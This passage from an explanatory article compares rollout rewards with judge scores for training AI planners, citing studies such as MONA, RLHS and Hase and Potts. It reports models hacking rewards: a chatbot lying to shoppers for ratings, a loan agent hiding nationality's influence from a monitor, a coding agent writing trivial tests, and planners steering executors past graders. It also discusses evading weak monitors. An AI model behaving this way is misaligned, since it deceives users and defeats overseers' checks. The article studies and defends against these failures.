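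The intrinsic teachers did worse on both collections, and their quality varied more. Questions from four separately trained SOAR teachers led to similar student performance, while students learned little or nothing from the questions of one of the three intrinsic teachers. There were too few teachers to tell how often such a failure would happen. SOAR's advantage was less clear on OlympiadBench, a collection that neither method had used for training. One set of SOAR questions beat the intrinsic teachers' questions on it, and the other only matched them.

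The intrinsic reward also narrowed the range of questions. By one measure, a set of 128 questions contained about 35 distinct ideas for the untrained teacher, 32 and 35 for teachers trained on student progress, and 11 for the intrinsic teachers. A student gains less and less from practising the same type of question, but an intrinsic teacher can keep earning reward by writing moderately hard questions of that type.

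#### What a judge might have preferred

When Sundaram and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check the questions, only 32.8 per cent of SOAR's best questions came with a fully correct answer, compared with 55 per cent of the intrinsic teachers' questions. A judge that rated questions by whether their answers were right would have scored the intrinsic teachers' questions higher, even though they taught students less. Measuring the student's progress avoided that mistake because it didn't require anyone to know in advance what makes a good exercise.

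A better judge might also have avoided it. About 63 per cent of SOAR's best questions were mathematically well posed, and a judge could have rewarded clear wording and variety as well as correctness. The experiment doesn't include such a judge, so it supports rewarding measured progress over one simple proxy, but is only indirect evidence for preferring measured progress to a judge's opinion. About two thirds of the questions that earned the teacher its reward had faulty answers, which would be a problem for anyone using them to teach people.

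#### The compute needed for progress as a reward

A reward based on learning takes far more compute than one based on a single attempt. *CompassPlay* (2026), which rebuilt SOAR as a baseline, used four sets of questions per teacher update and trained four copies of the student on each set, so each update took 16 short training runs. At that rate, the 200 updates that Sundaram and colleagues allowed would take 3,200 runs. *CompassPlay* ran its version only once, for 20 updates, with five departures from the original recipe.

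The repeated runs are necessary because the gains being measured are small. The trainers keep an improved student when its recent gains average more than 1 percentage point, a threshold equal to less than one extra correct answer on 64 problems. Sundaram and colleagues say the method's main limitation is the amount of computation it needs.

Training made the teacher more useful to a student but no better than the original model at solving the hard problems itself, so usefulness to another model seems to be a partly separate skill. This suggests that training a strong planner on the executor's results can teach it something that training on its own success would not.

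### Replies and reasoning scored by a simulated reader

In conversation, the second party is usually a person, whom trainers cannot run thousands of times from the same starting point. *CollabLLM* (2025) simulates the rest of the conversation instead. It defines a *multiturn-aware reward*, which scores a reply by how well whole conversations go when they continue from it:

$$\text{MR}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}_{t^f_j \sim P(t^f_j \mid t_{1:j})}\left[\, R^*(t_{1:j} \cup t^f_j \mid g) \,\right]$$

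Here $m_j$ is the model's reply at turn $j$, $t_{1:j}$ is the conversation up to and including that reply, $t^f_j$ is a simulated continuation, and $R^*$ rates the complete conversation against the user's goal $g$.

Rewarding a reply for how the simulated conversation continues can help with clarifying questions. If a user asks for a speech and the model asks who the audience is, that reply might get a low rating on its own because it contains no speech. In the simulated continuation, the user answers and the model writes a speech that suits the audience, so the question earns credit. The same reward would also credit a reply that led the simulated user to ask for something easier. A judge that sees only single replies would not automatically credit such a reply, but it would have to recognise the value of a clarifying question without seeing the continuation.

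In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a model when another model can predict its behavior from its reasoning. They want the reasoning to show accurately what influenced the answer. In a typical case, the model answers a question whose prompt includes a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X". A second model, the *simulator*, reads the question, the reasoning and the answer, then predicts what the first model would answer without the hint. The prediction is correct only if the reasoning makes clear whether the hint mattered.

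The simulator also makes a prediction from the answer alone. The reasoning counts as actively helpful if it turns a wrong prediction into a right one, and actively misleading if it does the reverse. Training gives different weights to these cases. The comparison resembles the uplift in TraceLift, which is measured against the executor's success without the planner's reasoning.

Success is measured against the first model's own answers, so there is no external grader with gaps to exploit. But that model could improve its score by becoming more predictable, for instance by always agreeing with professors or always ignoring them. Hase and Potts include many of the model's answers to the altered questions in its training data to keep those answers stable.

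The score for the predictions is the geometric mean of how often the simulator detects that a hint changed the answer and how often it correctly predicts that a hint made no difference. If the rates are 0.4 and 0.9, the score is 0.6. Training improved this score by about 35 points. For more general changes to a question, such as asking for the least likely option instead of the most likely, prediction accuracy rose by only 2 points.

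The training covered hints that argue for an answer, and the improvement did not carry over to hints that argue against one. It is therefore doubtful that the model learned to report its influences in general. It may have learned to mention only one kind of hint, which would still help a monitor that looks for that kind.

In the most efficient version, the model also rewrote its own reasoning when the simulator made a wrong prediction. It made up to ten attempts, stopping when the simulator succeeded, and then trained on the rewritten text. This was five times as efficient as reinforcement learning alone. Trainers of planners could try the same approach by having the strong model revise failed plans until the executor succeeds, although they would also be searching harder for plans that manipulate the executor.

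These results somewhat support the hope that rewarding a model for a reader's success can keep its written reasoning informative. They don't show that a weak reader is enough, because the main experiments trained a model with 120 billion parameters and used a simulator with 235 billion.

### When the partner changes

A helper that has learned only one partner's quirks should be of little use to another. *How to Train Your Advisor* trained its advisers with inexpensive models, partly to save money, and the advisers then helped more capable models. Training on 200 examples, with 20 passes through the data and eight pieces of advice per example, takes 32,000 runs of the executor, which would cost thousands of dollars with a leading commercial model.

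The tax adviser transferred well, raising GPT-5.2's accuracy from 67.2 to 85.6 per cent. The translation adviser helped GPT-5 much less than it had helped GPT-4o mini, with a gain of 1.6 points instead of 12.7, probably because GPT-5 already knew most of what the adviser had to offer. The software adviser reduced Gemini 3 Pro's average from 31.7 steps to 26.3, a saving of 17 per cent. (The paper's abstract gives 24.6 per cent for that model, but this matches the figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash.)

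CTRL's critic helped GPT-4o less consistently. Training the critic on one generator's results made it more useful to GPT-4o on CodeContests but less useful on LiveCodeBench. After five rounds of the trained critic's advice, GPT-4o solved 25.5 per cent of the CodeContests problems, up from 20.6, while five rounds of its own criticism brought no improvement. On LiveCodeBench, one round of advice from the untrained critic raised GPT-4o's score from 32.3 to 35.4 per cent, while the trained critic raised it only to 33.4.

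Explanations from the teacher trained by Cetin and colleagues also helped a student with 32 billion parameters. That student averaged 73.2, compared with 71.5 for a student trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about the same questions. One extra problem solved on the smallest of the three tests accounts for more than half of that difference, so it is safer to say that the small teacher matched the larger DeepSeek-R1.

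#### Advice fitted to one executor

The clearest sign that an adviser had adapted to its executor comes from tests of hidden preferences. The executor wrote reviews for five imaginary users, each of whom wanted a particular length or reading level, and the adviser learned these preferences only from rewards. A language model graded the reading level of the finished reviews, so even a rollout reward can depend on a judge, although that judge assesses the result instead of the advice.

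With GPT-4o mini, the trained adviser's reward for length reached 0.94 out of 1. Across the preference tests, its advice worked better than a prompt that listed every user's exact preferences, partly because the executor no longer had to find the right user in the list and partly because the adviser had learned to phrase requests so that this executor would comply. With GPT-5, performance on length was somewhat lower, which *How to Train Your Advisor* attributes to the advice being tailored to GPT-4o mini.

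This is harmless when the reward matches what people want, as it did here. But the adviser had found wording that influenced its executor more than a plain statement of the facts did. A planner could use the same skill to get its executor to exploit a faulty grader.

#### Strong helpers with weak partners

Few of these experiments pair a strong helper with a weaker executor, the arrangement that matters for controlling a strong model. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) does so in variants of chess where a strong engine has to cooperate with a much weaker one. Engines built for these partnerships outperformed a leading engine based on AlphaZero in the variants, although they were weaker at ordinary chess. The strongest moves are evidently not always the best ones to leave to a weak partner, as with the ingenious plan in the exam example. But the measured reward in chess is winning, so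 the result can't show whether a strong helper would lead its partner into reward hacking.

Xie and colleagues also compared critics and generators of different sizes before any training, and gave the critic test results. The table shows the relative change in the number of problems solved after revision.

| Generator | 7-billion critic | 14-billion critic | 32-billion critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | −33% | +22% | −11% |
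| 14 billion | −9% | −9% | +9% |
| 32 billion | 0% | +30% | +50% |

The paper concludes that critics less capable than their generators usually make things worse. Its figures support this only weakly, because of the three pairings with a smaller critic, one did worse, one didn't change and one improved by 30 per cent. Larger critics didn't reliably help either, and the largest one reduced the smallest generator's success. The changes for the 7-billion-parameter generator are all multiples of one ninth, so a single problem may account for 11 percentage points. Xie and colleagues then trained only the 32-billion-parameter critic with a generator of the same size, so they didn't test whether training would teach a large critic to help a small generator.

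### Which experiments compare the two signals

Of these experiments, only the loan experiment compared a frozen model's results with a judge's score as rewards for the same task. Researchers have also compared the two as sources of labels for reasoning steps, but that tests their value as training data for a reward model, not as rewards for a planner. The table separates direct comparisons from experiments that test only whether a model can learn from another model's success.

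| Experiment | Who helps whom | Was the helper the smaller model? | What the reward competed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct comparison** | | | |
| Loan decisions, Farquhar and colleagues | A summariser helps a frozen decision maker | Probably not; the two were probably the same size | A monitor's score, which covered only mentions of nationality |
| **Partial comparison** | | | |
| SOAR, Sundaram and colleagues | A teacher writes questions for a student | No, both were copies of one model | A reward for moderate difficulty, with no judge's opinion |
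| **Feasibility only** | | | |
| CTRL, Xie and colleagues | A critic helps a programmer | Same size in training; the paper calls it weaker than GPT-4o | Other critics, including GPT-4o |
| *How to Train Your Advisor* | An adviser helps a commercial model | Yes | Untrained advisers, automatic prompt improvement and direct reinforcement learning |
| Cetin and colleagues | A teacher explains solutions to a student | Same size in training; smaller than the 32-billion student | Explanations from other models |
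| Hase and Potts | A model's reasoning helps a simulator predict its answers | Yes, in the main experiments | Instructions to reason more openly |
| *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* | A chess engine helps a weaker partner | No, the helper was the stronger player | Engines designed for ordinary chess |

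## Choosing, combining and checking the signals

With only one direct comparison to go on, trainers have to choose a signal largely from the features of their own task. Five questions, asked in this order, settle most cases:

1. Can anyone grade the result, and how far do the trainers trust the grader? Without a grader there can be no rollout reward. If the grader has gaps that the strong model could find, rollouts are safer as a check on the judge than as a reward.
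2. Can the executor carry out good plans at all? Trainers can test this with plans that people wrote and know to be sound. If the executor fails with nearly all of them, the strong model will receive only zeros and learn nothing.
3. How long does a rollout take, and how much does it cost? Time matters more than compute when each update has to wait for the last one.
4. Can execution do harm? An executor that can send messages, spend money or reach other people's computers could do damage during training. Scoring a plan without carrying it out avoids this risk.
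5. Could the judge recognise a bad plan? Trainers can mix good plans with ones they know to be bad, including empty plans and known hacks, and see how the judge scores them.

If questions 1 to 4 reveal no obstacle, a rollout reward is usually the better choice, because it exposes plans that sound good but fail. If there is an obstacle and the judge passes the test in question 5, trainers can use the preference score. If neither signal is usable, it is better to split the task into smaller pieces or find a better judge than to train on whichever signal seems less bad.

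On question 1, few graders are perfect, and developers often use a flawed one and fix it when they notice a hack. Farquhar and colleagues thought in 2025 that this was still reasonable and that MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time. They would make an exception where developers cannot tolerate even rare disguised failures and do not trust their monitor to catch them all. Fixing the reward afterwards works only if someone notices the bad behaviour, can design a remedy that doesn't break the agent, and can switch the agent off and replace it, all before serious harm occurs.

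Question 5 is hardest for plans that hand the work to someone else. Filan described an AI that sets up a company or a computer program to pursue a goal. An overseer may correctly predict that the company or program will reach the goal, but not how. Lindner replied that approving such a plan amounts to approving whatever scores well on the outcome, which approval was meant to avoid. The test in question 5 should therefore include some of these plans. A commenter on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues suggested telling human raters to mark down a leap they cannot follow, even a correct one, and to prefer several steps that each make sense.

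### Three cases

Suppose a planner works on small programming tasks, and people have written thorough tests that neither the planner nor the executor can see or change, so the grader is trustworthy. A run takes minutes, and the executor can work in a sandbox, an isolated environment without network access. If the executor also succeeds when given good plans, the trainers should use a rollout reward. This recommendation would change if the planner wrote the tests itself, as in the MONA coding experiment, because it could then influence its own grader.

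Question 3 is enough to rule out a plan for several months of research. If each result takes three months, 500 sequential updates would take 125 years. The grading may also be unreliable, since experts can disagree for a long time about whether a project was worthwhile.

On judging work, Lindner told Filan that he finds research proposals much easier to evaluate than to come up with, and that he often recognises a student's idea as excellent even though he would not have had it himself. He suggested letting an agent work for perhaps an hour instead of a day, then asking whether its approach is good. He thinks that deciding how long a step can safely be requires both an analysis of possible threats and tests of how well overseers judge work of different lengths.

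The experimental evidence is less encouraging than Lindner's experience as a supervisor. When Ye and Benton trained a model on a weak grader's judgements of research plans, the model achieved only 39 per cent of the available gain before its plans got worse. An expert should therefore read a sample of plans throughout training, so the trainers know when to stop.

In the third case, a chatbot advises shoppers, and the only measure is their satisfaction. A shopper who gives a rating as the conversation ends is forecasting how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot has just shaped that forecast. MONA offers no extra protection here. Lindner pointed out that training on human ratings typically optimises a single response, which already makes it a kind of MONA, and one response is enough to mislead a shopper. Collecting ratings after real purchases would be slow and would require people to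 buy things on bad advice. Trainers can instead simulate the purchase and ask for the rating afterwards.

### Showing the judge a simulated outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *RLHS*, calling it Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. A shopper needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features and prices of three products, while the shopper has to ask about them. After the conversation, a simulated shopper decides whether to buy. A language model, used as a *world model*, supplies the outcome by predicting what happens next, and the shopper then rates the conversation.

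The difference from an immediate rating lies in whose beliefs about the products determine the score:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b_H(z)}\left[U(s,z)\right], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_W}\left[U(s,z)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, $z$ is the shopper's state of mind after the conversation, and $U$ is how well the shopper will fare. The shopper's beliefs are $b_H(z)$, and the world model's are $P_W$. The conversation affects what the shopper does in both cases, and in the foresight case only, it also affects the facts used to score that choice.

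In these experiments, a shopper who buys nothing gets a utility of 0, and one who buys a product without the required feature gets −1. Otherwise the utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so it is at most 1. Suppose the shopper requires 8K resolution and no television on offer has it, but the chatbot claims that the cheapest one does, and the shopper is 95 per cent sure this is true. The shopper then expects 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9 from buying it. An honest answer leads to no purchase and a value of 0, so the lie scores higher under foresight. With an accurate world model, the lie scores −1. If the world model wrongly reports 8K resolution a fifth of the time, the lie averages −0.6, which is still below the 0 for honesty.

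The table shows the results for an assistant with 7 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning. Satisfaction is on a scale from −1 to 1.

| When the shopper gives the rating | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by a 70-billion-parameter model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

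Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use two versions of a slightly larger assistant, one trained on immediate ratings and the other trained with hindsight. Immediate satisfaction was about the same, at 3.74 out of 5 for the first version and 3.69 for the second. Once buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, average satisfaction was 2.65 for the first and 3.71 for the second. The first version had a true utility of −0.16 and a regret rate, the share of buyers who chose to return the product, of 64 per cent, compared with 0.43 and 23 per cent for the second.

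This is good evidence that a judge should see the outcome when the outcome is simple and shows the harm directly. It is weaker evidence about weak judges, because the simulated shopper in the main experiments was a model about ten times the size of the assistant. Liang and colleagues expect long, multi-stage processes to need more elaborate simulations, so the method does not yet solve the problem of judging the research plan.

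#### The objection from MONA

Farquhar and colleagues object that hindsight addresses single-step hacks, such as telling users what they want to hear, but encourages multi-step ones. They cite their own loan experiment, in which the hack returned when approval was based on a frozen model's results. For future superhuman models, they think it safer to use foresight and deal with single-step hacks by other means, such as tools that help people judge work they could not judge unaided.

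The two experiments are compatible because hindsight helps when the outcome reveals the harm, but can lead an overseer to reward the harm when the outcome looks good. A shopper who learns that the television lacks 8K resolution knows what was wrong with the advice. In the loan task, an overseer who saw only the outcomes would see accurate decisions and approve the summaries that led to them, even though nationality had influenced the decisions.

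Trainers who use simulations should also show the judge the course of events, not just the final score. Filan imagined an AI that makes chemicals, one of which leaves him woozy and inclined to approve of anything. Lindner agreed that a simulator lets future reward leak into present approval, but thought that someone who watched the whole sequence beforehand would be more sceptical than someone who had already taken the chemical.

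### Why a judge trained on results can bring hacks back

Trainers might hope to get the best of both signals by running many plans once, then training a judge to predict the results. The judge would score new plans without seeing what they lead to, so it would appear to meet MONA's requirement. But suppose the trainers fit its scores $\hat{s}(p)$ by minimising the squared error

$$\sum_{p} \left(\hat{s}(p) - r_p\right)^2$$

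where $r_p$ is the measured reward from running plan $p$. With enough data, the best prediction is the average reward for that plan, $V^E(p)$, which is the rollout reward without the noise. In the exam example, the judge would learn to give plan C, the exploit, 0.9 instead of 0.3. In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues rule out such judges explicitly, as "synthetic process rewards which are reverse-engineered from outcomes".

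A judge that stays frozen after this training is somewhat safer than live rollouts. If no plan in its training data exploited the grader, the data contains no direct evidence that doing so earns a high score. This protection disappears if trainers keep updating the judge with results from the strong model's newest plans, which is also the usual way to keep its predictions accurate. Training the judge on true reward would avoid the problem, but someone would first have to recognise the hacks in the data, as the labelling in Heath's pilot required.

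### Filtering, auditing and averaging

The exam example shows what simpler combinations can do. The table repeats the invented scores for the four plans and adds plan E, which hides plan C's exploit behind plan D's impressive language.

| Plan | Rollout reward | Judge's score | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ingenious | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| B, plain | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
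| C, exploits the grader | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| D, empty | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| E, disguised exploit | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.8 |

Trainers can have the judge filter the plans and run only those that pass. If they reject every plan with a score below 0.4, C drops out, and B beats A and D in the rollouts. The filter also saves compute, since running only two of every eight plans cuts the rollouts by three quarters. But the judge may reject a good idea before anyone tries it. A threshold of 0.6 would exclude A, even if the executor could have made it work. The strong model also gets a higher reward for steering the executor if the plan passes the judge, as E does, so the filter doesn't remove that incentive.

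Another option is to train on the judge's scores and run a random sample of plans as an audit. The results never count as reward, so the strong model gains nothing by steering the executor. If one plan in twenty has D's fault, a sample of 60 plans will include at least one of them 95 per cent of the time. It makes sense to sample more heavily from the highest-scoring plans, because training makes those more common. Trainers give up the direct use of real results, and they can also lose the protection against steering if they respond carelessly to an audit. For example, an audit of plan C would show that the judge gave it 0.3 and the executor earned 0.9, and correcting the judge to match would teach it to approve the exploit.

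Averaging the two scores works here because the judge and the grader make their worst mistakes on different plans. Among the original four, B wins as long as the rollout reward has between 25 and 67 per cent of the weight. D wins below that range and C wins above it. However, an average lets a very high score on one signal compensate for a poor score on the other. Taking the lower score prevents this, but it penalises any plan that either signal undervalues. Neither rule stops plan E, and both reward the strong model for finding plans like it.

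### Combining real results with a forecast

*M-step myopia* uses real rewards for the next $M$ steps and the overseer's approval after that. If $M = 1$ stands for MONA, the quantity to maximise is

$$J_M = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i}^{i+M-1} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r^I_j \;+\; r^A_{i+M-1}\right]$$

When $M$ covers the whole task, this becomes ordinary RL, because nothing is left to forecast. In the equivalent for a planner, the executor carries out the first $M$ steps and the judge estimates the prospects from there. In the research case, the executor might run a one-day pilot before the judge scores the rest of the plan.

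A low discount factor also makes an agent short-sighted, but it reduces the weight of distant rewards gradually. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward 20 steps away still counts for 12 per cent of its value, whereas M-step myopia removes it from the sum. When $M$ is greater than 1, rewards beyond the cutoff still have some indirect influence. With $M = 3$, the score for the first step depends on how the agent behaves at the third, and training has shaped that behaviour using rewards up to the fifth. Farquhar and colleagues find the effects hard to predict, but think they are probably more benign than those of optimising for the distant rewards directly.

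How long $M$ can safely be depends on how complicated the hack is. In a variant of the camera gridworld with four semi-transparent boxes, Farquhar and colleagues varied whether the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before the agent learned to hack. Developers seldom know how complicated a hack would be, so the paper recommends a cautious estimate.

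The quality of the judge's forecast also matters. When trained with no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task, but it avoided hacking better than when trained with very noisy approval. If the judge is poor enough, trainers may do better to leave out its approval and rely on a short stretch of real results.

### Checks during and after training

Each of the following checks can expose some failures and will miss others.

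| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Change a forbidden variable and keep everything else the same | The variable affects the result, however well the plan hides this | Variables that nobody thought to change |
| Give the plans to a different executor | The plans depend on reactions peculiar to the first executor | Hacks that work with any executor, such as plan C |
| Compare measured reward with held-out true reward | The strong model has found a gap in the grader | Gaps that the held-out checks share |
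| Compare the plans with the weak model's own | The strong model's plans impress the judge but are no more useful | Plans that are useful but unsafe |
| Read plans from several stages of training | Behaviour is drifting before the scores show it | Cues too subtle for a reader |
| Examine plans on which the two signals disagree | The judge, the grader or the executor is at fault | Hacks that do well on both signals |

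The loan experiment shows why changing a variable can work better than only reading the agent's summaries. Late in training, the agent sometimes made an applicant look risky by stressing that the application contained no credit history. This was true of every application in the data, so a single summary of this kind looks prudent until someone changes the applicant's nationality and compares the summaries.

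If performance drops with a new executor, the strong model may have been manipulating the old executor, or it may simply have learned to give advice that suited that executor. Reading the plans whose results fell the most should help to tell these two explanations apart.

Held-out checks work only while trainers keep them out of the reward. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to breeding antibiotic-resistant bacteria, because training leaves the behaviour that the monitor cannot detect. A team that adds its held-out tests to the grader therefore needs new held-out tests.

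The comparison with the weak model's own plans comes from a comment on the MONA blog post. The commenter said that training on an overseer's approval could have three results: the agent does what the overseer would have done, it does things that are impressive but useless, or it finds useful actions the overseer would not have thought of. The MONA team argued in reply that their experiments showed the third, since true reward rose above its starting level. In the coding task, however, only the agent received the prompt that made it a bad programmer, so the overseer was in effect the stronger model.

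Reading samples gave an early warning in the same coding task. After 300 to 400 updates, both agents seemed to be improving. But on a problem about capitalising the words in a text, the agent trained with ordinary RL tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences. By about 500 updates, the ordinary RL agent was repeating one trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order and wrote code that returned its input unchanged.

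#### A disagreement check on the exam plans

To find disagreements, trainers subtract the judge's score from the rollout reward and start with the largest gaps in either direction. For the original four plans, this gives:

| Plan | Gap | What a closer look finds | What to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | −0.8 | The plan contains no usable instruction | The judge |
| C | +0.6 | Students after the fiftieth have clashing exams | The grader |
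| A | −0.3 | The method is sound, but the executor garbles it | The executor, or the way the plan explains the method |
| B | 0 | Nothing unusual | Nothing |

With eight rollouts per plan, the standard error is about 0.11 for C and D, so chance cannot plausibly explain their gaps. A's gap is only about twice its standard error of 0.14, so it would be worth running plan A more times before drawing a conclusion.

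A plan may do worse than the judge expected because the judge overrated it, as with D, or because it needed a more capable executor, as with A. Trainers can tell these cases apart by having the strong model carry out both plans itself in a sandbox, where A succeeds 95 per cent of the time and D only 10 per cent. A plan that does better than the judge expected may be a genuine discovery or an exploit. C is an exploit, but someone has to check the timetable for every student to find this out.

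This check would miss Plan E, since its gap is only 0.1, so trainers should also examine some plans that score highly on both signals.

Developers who find a hack may not have to start again from an untrained model. Farquhar and colleagues took a gridworld agent that always blocked the camera and continued its training with MONA, using ideal approval. It unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent trained from scratch.
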